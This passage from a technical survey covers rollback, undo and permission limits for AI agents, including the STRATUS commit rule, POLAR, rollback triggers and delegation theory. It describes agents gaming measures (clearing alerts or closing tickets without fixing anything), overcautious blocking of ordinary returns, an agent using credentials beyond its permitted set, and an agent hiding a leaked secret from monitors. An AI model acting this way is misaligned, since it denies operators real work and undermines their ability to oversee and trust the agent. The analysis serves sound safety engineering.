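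Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation. This follows almost directly from their definition of compensable, but it means that an operator can reduce the cost only beforehand, by choosing tools that offer cheap cancellation or by putting the costly steps last.

Another proposal is to undo only as far back as the earliest action that conflicts with the user's changed request. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this matched the quality of starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

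### Finding the way back before acting

Atomix lets a reversible action run immediately and uses its adapter's undo routine only if the transaction fails. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a recovery path before the action runs, and blocks the action if it finds none good enough.

For each type of work, POLAR relies on a human-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 that represents its writer's confidence in it. POLAR uses these entries to assemble a sequence of undo steps and scores each step.

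| How the action relates to its undo | Score |
|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | w |
| Another action reverses it while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it with a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an effect on the outside world | 0 |

POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose a booking can be undone by a cancellation with w = 0.95 and a fee that counts as a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the booking may go ahead. If the plan also has an outside effect that can't be undone, its score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks it. The threshold and weights are judgements, but an operator can see which step caused a refusal.

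Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score rose with POLAR in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the small model Qwen3-8B but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On the shop tasks, the score for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

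The shop results probably reflect false denials. POLAR blocked gpt-oss-120B from processing returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, because its list classified both as having outside effects. Returns and exchanges are a large part of a shop's customer service. Kang and colleagues did not label which blocked actions were harmful, so the scores don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

It is also doubtful that the recovery paths caused the gains on the airline tasks. One variant of POLAR lacked most kinds of entry, so it could find an undo for almost no changes and blocked nearly all of them. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in the same tests. Qwen3-8B is a weak agent and may have made so many wrong changes that blocking most of them helped. The same rule would block more good work from a stronger agent, which makes fewer wrong changes.

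POLAR never runs the undo steps or saves the data they would need, so a high score doesn't guarantee that recovery will work. *CoAgent* (2026) addresses this by building the undo into each tool. Before the tool acts, a preparation step saves whatever the undo will need. For a command that deletes a database, this step copies the structure and all the rows, and a separate script can rebuild the database from that copy. Tools whose effects can't be reversed, such as those for payments and external email, have to wait until every agent ahead of the agent calling them has committed, much as in Atomix.

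The preparation takes time and storage even when nothing goes wrong, and copying a large database could take far longer than deleting it. CoAgent also discards the saved copy when the agent's session commits. If somebody discovers the next day that the agent deleted the wrong database, the script can no longer restore it.

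## Deciding when to roll back

Even a reliable undo routine helps only if the rollback starts in time. The rule that starts an automatic rollback is its trigger. A trigger may react too late, miss the harm completely, or cause a false rollback, which reverts a harmless change and loses any value it added.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it detects | How soon it reacts | What it misses |
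|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | A fault that somebody thought to test for | When the test finishes | Faults outside the test, or that appear only in real use |
| Worsened health measure | A decline since before the change | Once the measure has had time to respond | Harm that the measure doesn't cover or that comes later |
| Breached limit | A measure crossing a fixed value | After the measure crosses it, often over a set period | Any decline that stays within the limit |
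| Timer without confirmation | Lost contact, or nobody vouching for the change | At the deadline | Any harm that the person or program confirming the change overlooks |

A test gives a quick and definite result, but only about the behavior it was written to check. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents keep an online application running while faults keep arriving. To imitate bugs that slip through testing, it includes faulty code changes that passed every unit test of the affected service. Combining different tests can catch faults that a single test misses. In one repair problem, an application was running the wrong program file. A status check showed every component up and running, but 115 of the 117 simulated customer requests sent by a second check failed.

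A health measure can detect faults that nobody anticipated, but it may take a while. Suppose a monitor tracks the success rate over an agent's last 100 actions. The rate is 95% when a change makes half of all later actions fail. It then falls by 0.45 points per action on average, so a monitor that triggers at 80% takes about 34 actions to react. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a monitor with separate counters for each newly installed version of an agent's skills. Separate counters keep old successes from hiding new failures, but they start with little data.

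A fixed limit is less sensitive to small fluctuations than a before-and-after comparison. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests limits such as 50% errors within 60 seconds, or five timeouts in a row, to stop agents from calling a failing service. The same kind of limit can start a rollback. The network-repair system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reverts a change if health metrics pass a threshold or a check after the action fails. With a 50% limit, a change that raises the error rate from 1% to 20% stays in place, but a repair that lowers it from 60% to 55% is rolled back.

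Rollback timers come from network engineering, where a bad change can cut the connection the engineer needs to undo it. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a provisional commit, in which the device applies the new configuration but returns to the old one unless a confirmation arrives within 600 seconds, the default. Because the device runs the timer itself, the rollback works even if nobody can reach the device. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, requires this reversal, according to the rule quoted by Hansford (2013) in *RFC Errata*. The device also reverts if the engineer's session ends early, unless the engineer has marked the commit as persistent, according to the exchange in Kent (2019), *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*.

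The rollback timer reverts any change that nobody confirms, including good ones. In NANOG's *junos config commit question*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, one engineer describes setting a five-minute deadline on the device and a kitchen timer for three minutes. Without the kitchen timer, the engineer forgets to confirm and the device discards the work. Software can send the confirmation instead. Juniper's *confirmed commit from platform* describes a program that returns "True" to confirm the change or "False" to roll it back. For an AI agent's changes, that program should probably be separate from the agent, because an agent that has misjudged its change is likely to confirm it.

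### The STRATUS commit rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turned the before-and-after comparison into a formal rule and proved a guarantee about it. STRATUS repairs failures in cloud applications without human help. It has a detection agent, a diagnosis agent, a mitigation agent that carries out repairs, and an undo agent that reverses repairs that don't work. The severity of a system state s is

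μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|,

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service agreements (promises to customers about matters such as speed), and |L| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. With illustrative weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with five alerts, two violations and one unhealthy server has a severity of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12.

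The mitigation agent records the current state, s_before, and then runs a plan of at most K = 20 commands as one transaction. It commits the result if the system has not crashed and

μ(s_after) ≤ μ(s_before).

Otherwise the undo agent restores s_before, and the mitigation agent can try another plan. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo is exact, so U(s_after) = s_before.
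- No transaction has more than K commands.

From these they prove that visible severity never rises above its starting value. "Visible" here means visible to the other agents, which see the system only between transactions. Let b be the severity when the detection agent finds the failure. The first visible state has severity b, so the claim holds at the start. Now suppose it holds for some visible state s_i, so that μ(s_i) ≤ b. The next visible state, s_(i+1), can arise in three ways:

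- An agent only reads information. The state stays the same, so μ(s_(i+1)) = μ(s_i) ≤ b.
- A transaction commits. The commit rule gives μ(s_(i+1)) ≤ μ(s_i) ≤ b.
- A transaction aborts. Exact undo gives s_(i+1) = s_i, so the severity is again at most b.

The claim therefore holds for every visible state, by induction. This argument doesn't use the value of K. The limit is there to keep a transaction from growing too long or complex.

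### Testing the guarantee

The proof follows from its assumptions, but it covers only what μ measures at the moment of the commit. If an agent deletes old customer records that nobody is requesting, the deletion may cause no alert, violation or lost capacity. Severity would then stay the same, which the rule allows, so the deletion would commit. STRATUS separately blocks some destructive commands, but the commit rule would not stop this one.

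The weights also let a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. In the example with a severity of 12, an agent might clear three minor alerts but cause one new service violation. The severity falls to 2 + 6 + 3 = 11, so the agent commits the change even though it breaks another promise to customers.

The assumption of exact undo is also hard to meet. STRATUS saves the configuration of each object before the agent changes it, and undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects commands that have no undo or makes them reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has its own internal state or interacts with outside systems.

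Common repairs may be harder to undo than the assumption implies. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) rates their reversibility r from 0 to 1, using 30 recovery records that people had labelled. Restoring a configuration scores 0.90, shifting traffic 0.30, draining 0.20 and restarting only 0.10. The system in that paper, GuardedAct, combines r with the action's blast radius B:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r),

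where B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. An action runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. Draining with half the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and just passes. With the largest blast radius, it scores 0.2.

Errors in undo can add up because STRATUS compares each transaction with the state just before it, not with the original failure. If every imperfect undo left severity one point higher, ten failed attempts would raise it from 15 to 25, and no single comparison would show the total increase. Operators therefore need to test whether undo is exact before they rely on the guarantee. Undo may also fail after a total crash because the undo agent has to send commands to a system that may not respond, a problem that a timer on the device itself doesn't have.

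Users, unlike the other agents, experience everything that happens inside a transaction. The limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long they wait, because one command may take a second and another several minutes. Tian and colleagues use a measure that includes this period:

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt,

where e is the fraction of requests that fail, ℓ is the fraction slower than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per unit of time. If 30% of 1,000 requests a minute fail for five minutes, D is 1,500. A transaction that ends with the service healthy can commit under STRATUS's rule however large D was.

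In the SRE-Marathon tests, four of the agent methods caused 24–51% more degradation than leaving the application alone when they used the model Kimi K2.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced degradation by 7–23% compared with no action.

### A transaction can be too short

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent moves work off a faulty server. It stops new work from going to the server, removes the programs running there, and starts more copies elsewhere. Severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, presumably because the application has less capacity until the new copies are ready. STRATUS compares only the severity before and after the whole transaction, so it commits the repair because 9 ≤ 12.

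If K = 1, every command is its own transaction. The command that raises severity from 12 to 18 fails the comparison, and the undo agent returns the system to 12. The agent never reaches the rest of the plan, which would have lowered severity to 9, and retrying the plan gives the same result. The operator loses a three-point improvement even though the measurements are accurate and undo works perfectly.

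In general, an agent can complete a plan only if it can divide the plan into transactions of at most K commands, each ending with severity no higher than at its start. For 12→18→9, the rise to 18 and the fall to 9 have to be in the same transaction.

Short transactions do protect users from some bad plans. In another of the paper's examples, the agent tries to install a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS reverts everything. With K = 1, the rollback would have come at 24. An operator could keep the long transaction but have STRATUS roll back immediately if severity exceeds 20. That limit would stop the faulty installation at 24 and still allow the server repair. But it would also block a successful upgrade in the paper, in which severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11.

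Chen and colleagues varied the total number of steps an agent could take on a problem from 3 to 30. With GPT-4o, success rose from 0% at 3 steps to 53.5% at 10 and levelled off after 15, so they chose K = 20. Three of the four types of problem required only detecting or explaining a failure, not changing anything, so an agent with three steps probably fails because it can't finish its investigation. We can't tell from these results how many good repairs a shorter transaction would revert.

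### What STRATUS achieved

Chen and colleagues tested repairs on 13 problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into running applications. The table gives the share of problems repaired with GPT-4o.

| System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

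STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the earlier agents, and this also held with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. But it took an average of 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the best earlier agent.

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, apparently because failed repairs left damage that made later attempts harder. On ITBench, undo made no difference. STRATUS could clear the alerts in eight of the ITBench problems by restarting the failing programs, so it rarely needed to reverse anything. It also corrected many of its own mistakes on the next attempt, such as an invented name for a program version. Because these tests only compare undoing failed attempts with leaving them in place, they don't show whether μ is better than other ways of deciding which attempts to undo.

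Newer models have since replaced all three that Chen and colleagues used. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) reran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems, and it repaired 78.5% of the failures. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo system, repaired 75.6% with the same model. With unrelated temporary disturbances added, STRATUS repaired 61.1% and Claude Code repaired 76.3%.

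Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's undo and retry for its top score. But its three-point lead is small and disappeared under disturbances, and the two systems differ in other ways. The large benefit in the 2025 tests may therefore have depended partly on weaker models that made more damaging mistakes. Several researchers worked on both papers, so SREGym isn't a fully independent check, although they had little reason to understate the benefit.

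All of these results come from test systems, as is common in this field. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, used an AI model to screen the abstracts of 1,003 studies of reliability and scaling, and found that only 15.8% of the studies used production data or deployments.

### False alarms

STRATUS's proof assumes that only the agents change the system. On a real network, a disk may fail while the agents are only reading logs, and severity can then rise above b. If such a fault occurs during a transaction, STRATUS may revert a good repair. Suppose a repair lowers severity from 12 to 8, but an unrelated fault adds 6 before the comparison. Severity is now 14, above the original 12, so the undo agent removes the repair and severity rises to 18. An unrelated recovery can also make a harmful change look acceptable.

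Such overlaps can be common in a busy system. Tian and colleagues found that 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts in their three applications were compatible with more than one active fault. They deliberately kept about six faults active at once, so these shares are probably higher than in ordinary operation.

Requiring stronger evidence before accepting or rejecting a change makes mistakes less likely, but it takes more data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated this tradeoff for agents that propose updates to themselves. When the evaluator was strongly biased in favour of updates, a simple acceptance rule accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a stricter statistical test accepted none. With the smallest sample of 5,000, the stricter test detected only 53–76% of real improvements, depending on the bias, while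 the simple rule detected 100%. With 20,000, the stricter test also detected 100%. An agent that makes a few repairs a day may never collect that much evidence, so its operator has to tolerate either more harmful updates or more missed improvements.

A false alarm does less harm if the operator keeps the rolled-back change instead of discarding it. *Governed Capability Evolution* describes a "soft demotion", which removes a new version from live use but keeps it for further testing. If the tests show that the version was sound, the operator can restore it.

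### Late rollbacks and delayed harm

Even the right rollback may take time to help. In one SRE-Marathon run, a fault gave a shop's checkout service an invalid program version at minute 62. An agent rolled the service back at minute 65, and a health check was passing again by minute 70. A trigger that checked at minute 66 might have marked the rollback as failed. In another run with the same type of fault, Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's policy rejected. It rolled back at minute 52, and the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair could take effect.

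Repairs were also rare across the main tests, where no method fixed more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, though, and the benchmark called the agent once every two minutes, so slower repairs did not count.

Some changes do no harm until conditions shift. In one SREGym problem, a hotel-booking application times out a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. That setting might cause no trouble under light load, so an agent that introduced it could pass the commit rule. SREGym then applies a load of 3,000 requests a second and a brief shortage of processing power. Requests time out, the application retries them all at once, and the retries keep it overloaded after the shortage ends.

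Clark and colleagues explain that by then the agent has to restore the old setting, remove a limit on the application's resources, and restart the application to clear the overload. Restoring a checkpoint of the configuration would bring back the old setting but wouldn't stop the flood of retries.

Waiting longer before committing catches more delayed harm, and SREGym's own check continues monitoring such systems to distinguish recovery from relapse. But STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time, so if each transaction included ten minutes of observation, it could complete at most six repairs an hour, and other failures would have to wait.

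Chen and colleagues suggest that their guarantee would help with side effects that don't immediately trigger alerts. That seems doubtful, since μ counts alerts, service violations and lost capacity. If a side effect changes none of these before the commit, STRATUS keeps it.

### Repeated attempts

Retrying was essential to STRATUS's success, since its first plan worked on only 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. It retried at least five times on more than 30% of the problems. Each failed attempt may look harmless from outside the transaction even though it harms users. If the agent tried the faulty installation ten times, the severity visible from outside would stay at 15, but users would go through ten periods in which severity reached 30.

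STRATUS stops after nine retries. AWS warns against retrying without an automatic cutoff, because agents can keep calling a failing service and add to its load. A cutoff could also depend on the total harm to users, measured for example by Tian and colleagues' D. A few very disruptive attempts would then end the loop sooner than many mild ones.

STRATUS carries some of the agent's reasoning over to the next attempt, as AgentRewind does with its notes, so the agent is less likely to repeat a failed plan. A correct diagnosis also reduces the number of repair attempts. In SREGym without disturbances, STRATUS averaged 1.88 attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong.

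### Satisfying the measure without fixing the fault

An agent that keeps retrying until a measure improves may improve it without fixing the fault. In the eight ITBench problems, the benchmark's fault injector could not recognise a program after it restarted, so restarting the program removed the symptoms and cleared the alert. ITBench measured success mainly by the absence of alerts and counted these problems as solved. In a real system, a restart would not correct a wrong setting or a defective disk, and the failure could soon return.

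SREGym makes this harder by hiding its fault injector from the agent and testing the running system instead of its alerts. In runs without disturbances, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had diagnosed incorrectly. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that worked, or corrected its diagnosis along the way, so not all of those repairs were lucky.

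An agent could also lower μ by switching off an alert, which reduces |A| without helping anyone. *Cordon* has a commit rule that can block this. It permits a commit only if the transaction is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy, its outside effects are still on hold, and its local changes are recoverable. If the policy forbids changing alerts, the transaction fails no matter how much μ has improved. An authorised restart that only hides a fault could still pass, so an operator would also need to check the service's health.

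## How a boundary loses or protects value

A scope boundary can lose value or protect it, depending largely on how far the agent's target differs from what the operator wants. For example, an agent that clears an alert without fixing the fault has improved a measure but not the service.

### The cap on optimisation

Suppose first that there is no difference. Let V(a) be the true value of action a to the operator, and assume that the agent always takes the permitted action with the highest V. Every action in A_S also belongs to A, so

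max V(a) over A_S ≤ max V(a) over A.

The boundary caps what an agent can achieve, no matter how capable it is. If the best action lies inside A_S, no value is lost. Otherwise, the loss is the difference in value between the best action overall and the best action in A_S. For example, an agent that may edit only the booking application can't properly fix a bug in a shared library, however well it programs. A boundary can't improve the result for an agent that always chooses the best action available to it.

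The conclusion changes if the agent maximises a measured score M(a) that only approximates V(a). Suppose a company judges a customer-support agent by the share of tickets it closes. The agent has four ways of working, with these illustrative figures:

| Way of working | In the narrow scope | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send standard answers | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Check the customer's account, then answer | Yes | 70 | 68 |
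| Correct billing errors as well | No | 90 | 85 |
| Close tickets without answering | No | 100 | 20 |

With no boundary, the agent closes tickets without answering them, and the company gets a true value of 20. Under the narrow scope, the agent checks accounts and answers tickets, which raises the true value to 68. If the company also lets the agent correct billing errors, the true value rises to 85. If it then lets the agent close tickets without answering them, the true value drops back to 20.

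An agent that maximised true value would reach 85 with no boundary, so the narrow scope would lower its result by 17 points. When the agent maximises the score instead, the same scope protects 48 points. Greater skill can also make the result worse. Without a boundary, an agent that never thinks of closing tickets unanswered reaches 85, while a more inventive one that thinks of it gets 20.

A company that knew the true value of every option would forbid only the last one. Usually it knows the true values of only the familiar options, so when it sets a narrow scope, it is betting that at least one unfamiliar option scores well but does harm.

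### Restricting an agent that knows more

Economists call this problem delegation. A principal, such as the head of a firm, lets a better-informed agent decide. The agent wants something different, and the principal can't tie the agent's pay to the result, so the principal can only limit the agent's choices. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the theory to work by Bengt Holmström from 1978 and 1984. In Holmström's model, the principal selects a subset of the possible actions, which plays the same role as A_S. The agent then observes the state of the world, which the principal can't see, and takes the action it likes best from the subset.

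Suppose an application needs between 0 and 100 extra units of computing capacity, with every amount equally likely. Only the agent can determine the amount needed, and it always aims to buy b units too many. The operator's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent buys and what the application needs. The table gives the average loss for two illustrative values of b.

| Arrangement | b = 10 | b = 30 |
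|---|---|---|
| The operator buys 50 units without consulting the agent | 833 | 833 |
| The agent buys as much as it likes | 100 | 900 |
| The agent buys up to the best cap | 87 (cap of 90) | 540 (cap of 70) |

The best cap is 100 − b. A cap matters only when the agent wants to exceed it, which happens when the need is greater than the cap minus b. If b = 10, the best cap is 90 and those needs run from 80 to 100. They average 90, so no other fixed amount would fit them better.

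With b = 30, letting the agent choose freely is worse than ignoring what it knows, but letting it choose under a cap is much better than either. The cap falls as b grows. At b = 50, the agent has no discretion and always buys 50 units. Holmström showed more generally that if the permitted set is a single range, an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. Later writers called this the ally principle.

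A single range isn't always best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. In other cases the permitted set may need a gap. Suppose the application needs either 20 or 80 units, but the agent reacts too weakly to what it sees and wants to buy 45 in the first case and 55 in the second. If the operator allows only 20 or 80, the agent picks whichever is closer to what it wants, which is the right amount both times. If the operator also allowed everything in between, the agent would miss by 25 units each time.

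Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, point out that the ally principle can fail in such cases, so a better-aligned agent may deserve less discretion. Their own model is closer to the support agent's situation. The agent proposes one project from a list of possible projects. The principal can check what that project is worth but can't see what else was on the list.

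The motivating case is a regulator that reviews mergers and wants to maximise the total benefit to firms and consumers. Suppose merger A would earn a firm 10 in profit and cost consumers 4, for a total of 6, while merger B would earn the firm 6 and save consumers 3, for a total of 9 (the numbers are illustrative). If the regulator permits any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes A because it earns more. If the regulator permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm proposes B, and the total rises from 6 to 9. But if B isn't possible, the stricter rule blocks A, and the total benefit of 6 is lost.

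If B is possible with probability q, the stricter rule yields 9q on average and the looser one yields 6, so the stricter rule is better when q is above 2/3. If A's total benefit were only 1, the stricter rule would be better whenever q exceeded 1/9. Armstrong and Vickers prove more generally that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should forbid some that are strictly beneficial. Forbidding a barely beneficial project loses almost no value when that project is the only one available, and at other times it pushes the agent toward a much better one.

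They also find that the principal should permit a project only if its benefit to the principal exceeds a minimum above zero, and that this minimum should rise with the agent's own gain from the project. In the support example, the company should demand the strongest evidence of true value for the actions with the highest scores. They find too that, under fairly general conditions, the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. A more capable agent will probably find more ways to do a task, so if its aims haven't moved closer to the operator's, its capability is a reason for a stricter boundary.

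### Which assumptions carry over to AI agents

The basic setting of delegation theory fits AI agents well. An operator can't motivate an agent with a bonus, and the agent often knows more about the task because it has just read the files. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, but that misalignment can still show up in undesirable ways. Delegation theory applies even without a hidden agenda, as long as the agent's choices differ from the operator's in a consistent direction. Giving the agent a poorly chosen score to maximize can cause such a difference.

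Other assumptions fit AI agents less well. The agents in these models never make mistakes and can't leave the permitted set, whereas an AI agent may misread an error message or find a stronger credential in an unrelated file that could let it act outside that set. Armstrong and Vickers's principal can verify a project's value once the agent proposes it, but the support company sees only that a ticket is closed, so it can't write a rule that permits actions based on their true value.

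The assumption that fits AI systems worst is that the principal knows how the agent's preferences differ from its own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call this unrealistic in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In the capacity example, a wrong guess about the difference increases the loss. An operator who believes the agent overbuys by 10 sets a cap of 90. If the agent actually overbuys by 30, the average loss is 633, compared with 540 under the right cap.

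*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a decision maker who doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or harm. A designer chooses which facts about patients to reveal to the AI, which then reports which patients need a risky treatment. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each unneeded one −1, and no treatment 0. If the designer knows that 25% of patients need the treatment, the best policy without the AI is to treat nobody, which yields 0. If the designer reveals only a characteristic that picks out 1% of patients, the AI can get at most that 1% treated, so the result lies between −0.01 and +0.01 per patient. A characteristic that picks out 10% widens the range to between −0.1 and +0.1.

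Giving the AI more influence therefore improves the best case and worsens the worst case, so the choice depends on how much weight the designer gives each. The limit on harm also depends on what the designer knows without relying on the AI. The AI can't claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, because that would contradict the known figure of 25%. If half of all patients needed treatment, the AI could get either the 1% or the 99% treated, and picking out a small group would no longer limit the harm. For software agents, the equivalent of the 25% figure is a fact the operator can check without the agent, such as how many records a clean-up job should affect.

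The designer in this model restricts information rather than actions, and the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile. Herrmann and colleagues allow for cases in between. They weigh an agent's accuracy and alignment together with its reach, the set of actions available to it. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed. On her own she always opens it and gets 2 on average. If Bob chooses for her, he can first rule out one of the wrong amounts. He would get her 2.33 on average if he wanted what she wants. But he values each prize at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. This reduces her average to 1.92, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

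Reach can reverse that result. In another example, Alice faces a box drawn from a set of three, while Bob's set contains the same three plus two good ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but the average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Alice would gain from delegating even if Bob kept a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach makes things worse if the extra options are bad, as the fourth option is for the support company.

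They also prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every kind of decision needs an agent that is nearly perfectly aligned with her. Once she learned what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with how it ranks the possible actions. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, so an operator can permit actions class by class with a less aligned agent than she would need to remove the boundary. The proof applies to agents that consistently maximise expected value. Real language models don't, but that probably makes unlimited delegation to them harder to justify.

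### When a class of actions is worth permitting

An operator who decides class by class needs a way to compare the gain from permitting a class of actions with the damage it may do. Consider a class such as correcting customers' bills. With probability 1 − p the agent acts correctly, and the operator gains v. With probability p it makes an error. The operator can undo a share r of the errors, at a cost of c each, and every other error causes a loss of L. The average cost of an error is therefore (1 − r)L + rc, and the expected value of permitting one action is

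(1 − p)v − p[(1 − r)L + rc].

If forbidding the action yields nothing, the operator should permit the class when this is positive. Take the illustrative figures p = 0.02, v = $50, L = $10,000 and c = $100. If no error can be undone, the value is

0.98 × $50 − 0.02 × $10,000 = $49 − $200 = −$151.

If the operator can undo 95% of errors, it is

$49 − 0.02 × (0.05 × $10,000 + 0.95 × $100) = $49 − $11.90 = $37.10.

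The agent is equally error-prone in both cases, so rollback alone is the reason the operator should permit the class instead of forbidding it. Setting the formula to zero gives a break-even at r ≈ 0.76, so an undo routine that works for half of the errors wouldn't be enough.

Rollback also reduces how much evidence the operator needs about the agent. With no undo, the class is worth permitting only if p is below about 0.5%, which would take around 600 error-free trials to support by the 3/n rule of thumb that Bracciale and colleagues used. With r = 0.95, p only has to be below about 7.8%, which would take about 40 error-free trials.

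Human approval can also make the class worth permitting. Suppose a person checks each action at a cost of $5 and catches 90% of errors before they take effect. The table compares the arrangements, again with illustrative figures.

| Arrangement | Expected value per action |
|---|---|
| No undo, no approval | −$151.00 |
| No undo, with approval | $24.00 |
| 95% of errors undone, no approval | $37.10 |
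| 95% of errors undone, with approval | $42.81 |

Approval is still worth adding at r = 0.95, because it costs $5 and prevents errors that would cost $10.71 on average. Above r ≈ 0.98, it costs more than it saves. This assumes the person never rejects a correct action. If they rejected 5% of correct actions, the $24 would fall to $21.55.

The 90% catch rate matters far more than the $5 review cost. Without an undo, approval has to catch at least 78% of errors to be worthwhile, and a person who catches half of them leaves the class at −$56. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen guesses that somebody could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. At $60 an hour, that costs 10 to 25 cents per action. But if such a quick check catches only half of the errors, the saving of nearly $5 doesn't come close to making up for the ones it misses.

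A reviewer may also depend on the agent for information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal and real authority. A manager who signs off on every decision holds formal authority, but a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority. An agent that misread a bill will repeat the mistake when it describes its correction to the reviewer, so the reviewer needs to see the bill.

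#### Errors that undo doesn't reach

The formula can mislead if the errors that can't be undone are also the most damaging. Suppose the operator still undoes 95% of errors, but the remaining 5% cost $100,000 each. The value falls from $37.10 to −$52.90, although p and r haven't changed. L therefore has to be the average loss from the errors that aren't undone, not from all errors. How much damage an error does and whether it can be undone can be closely linked, as at PocketOS, where one request deleted both the data and the backups in the customer's account.

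Miclchen also points out that monitoring and rollback can fail on the same actions. If a monitor catches a share m of bad actions and the operator can reverse a share r, the share that does lasting harm is (1 − m)(1 − r) only if the two protections fail independently. With m = 0.9 and r = 0.95, that would be one bad action in 200. But leaking a secret inside an innocent-looking message is both hard to detect and impossible to reverse. An agent deliberately trying to cause harm would look for such actions, so the formula could greatly underestimate the risk from that agent. Making more actions reversible still leaves the agent fewer harmful options, but miclchen acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated how much this helps.

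Forbidding an action doesn't always yield zero value, either. If the agent responds to a refusal by taking another route worth $40, permitting a class worth $37.10 per action loses $2.90 each time. This is Armstrong and Vickers's result in a new setting. The class is beneficial, but the agent will take the better route only if the operator forbids the class. If the only other route is riskier, forbidding the class can do more harm than the formula implies. The formula also omits the value lost when a faulty trigger reverts good changes too early.

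Operators who can't reliably undo an agent's actions tend to forbid more than they would like. Miclchen gives the example of a person who could save an hour a day by letting an agent handle email and appointments, but grants only read access for fear of one bad message. The proposed remedy turns each email into a draft and each appointment into a provisional one, which a person approves in batches. This gives the agent wider permissions, but the reviewer has to spend time on approvals, and emails and appointments are delayed. If the agent treats a waiting email as sent, it may also follow up on something the recipient hasn't seen.

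### The option value of reversible choices

The formula treats the decision as one made today with today's knowledge. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered how the prospect of learning more later affects the decision to develop wild land. Because the wilderness can't be recovered after development, preserving it has an extra value, now usually called option value, which comes from being able to decide again with better information. This holds even for a decision maker who isn't averse to risk.

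Suppose an agent could delete an old archive and save $100 in storage, of which $10 falls in the first month. There is a 10% chance that somebody will turn out to need the archive, in which case losing it costs $800. All these figures are illustrative. Deleting it today is worth

$100 − 0.1 × $800 = $20,

so an agent that compares only deleting with keeping forever would delete it. But suppose that within a month it will become clear whether anybody needs the archive. The agent can wait, give up the first $10, and delete only if nobody does. That is worth

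0.9 × $90 = $81.

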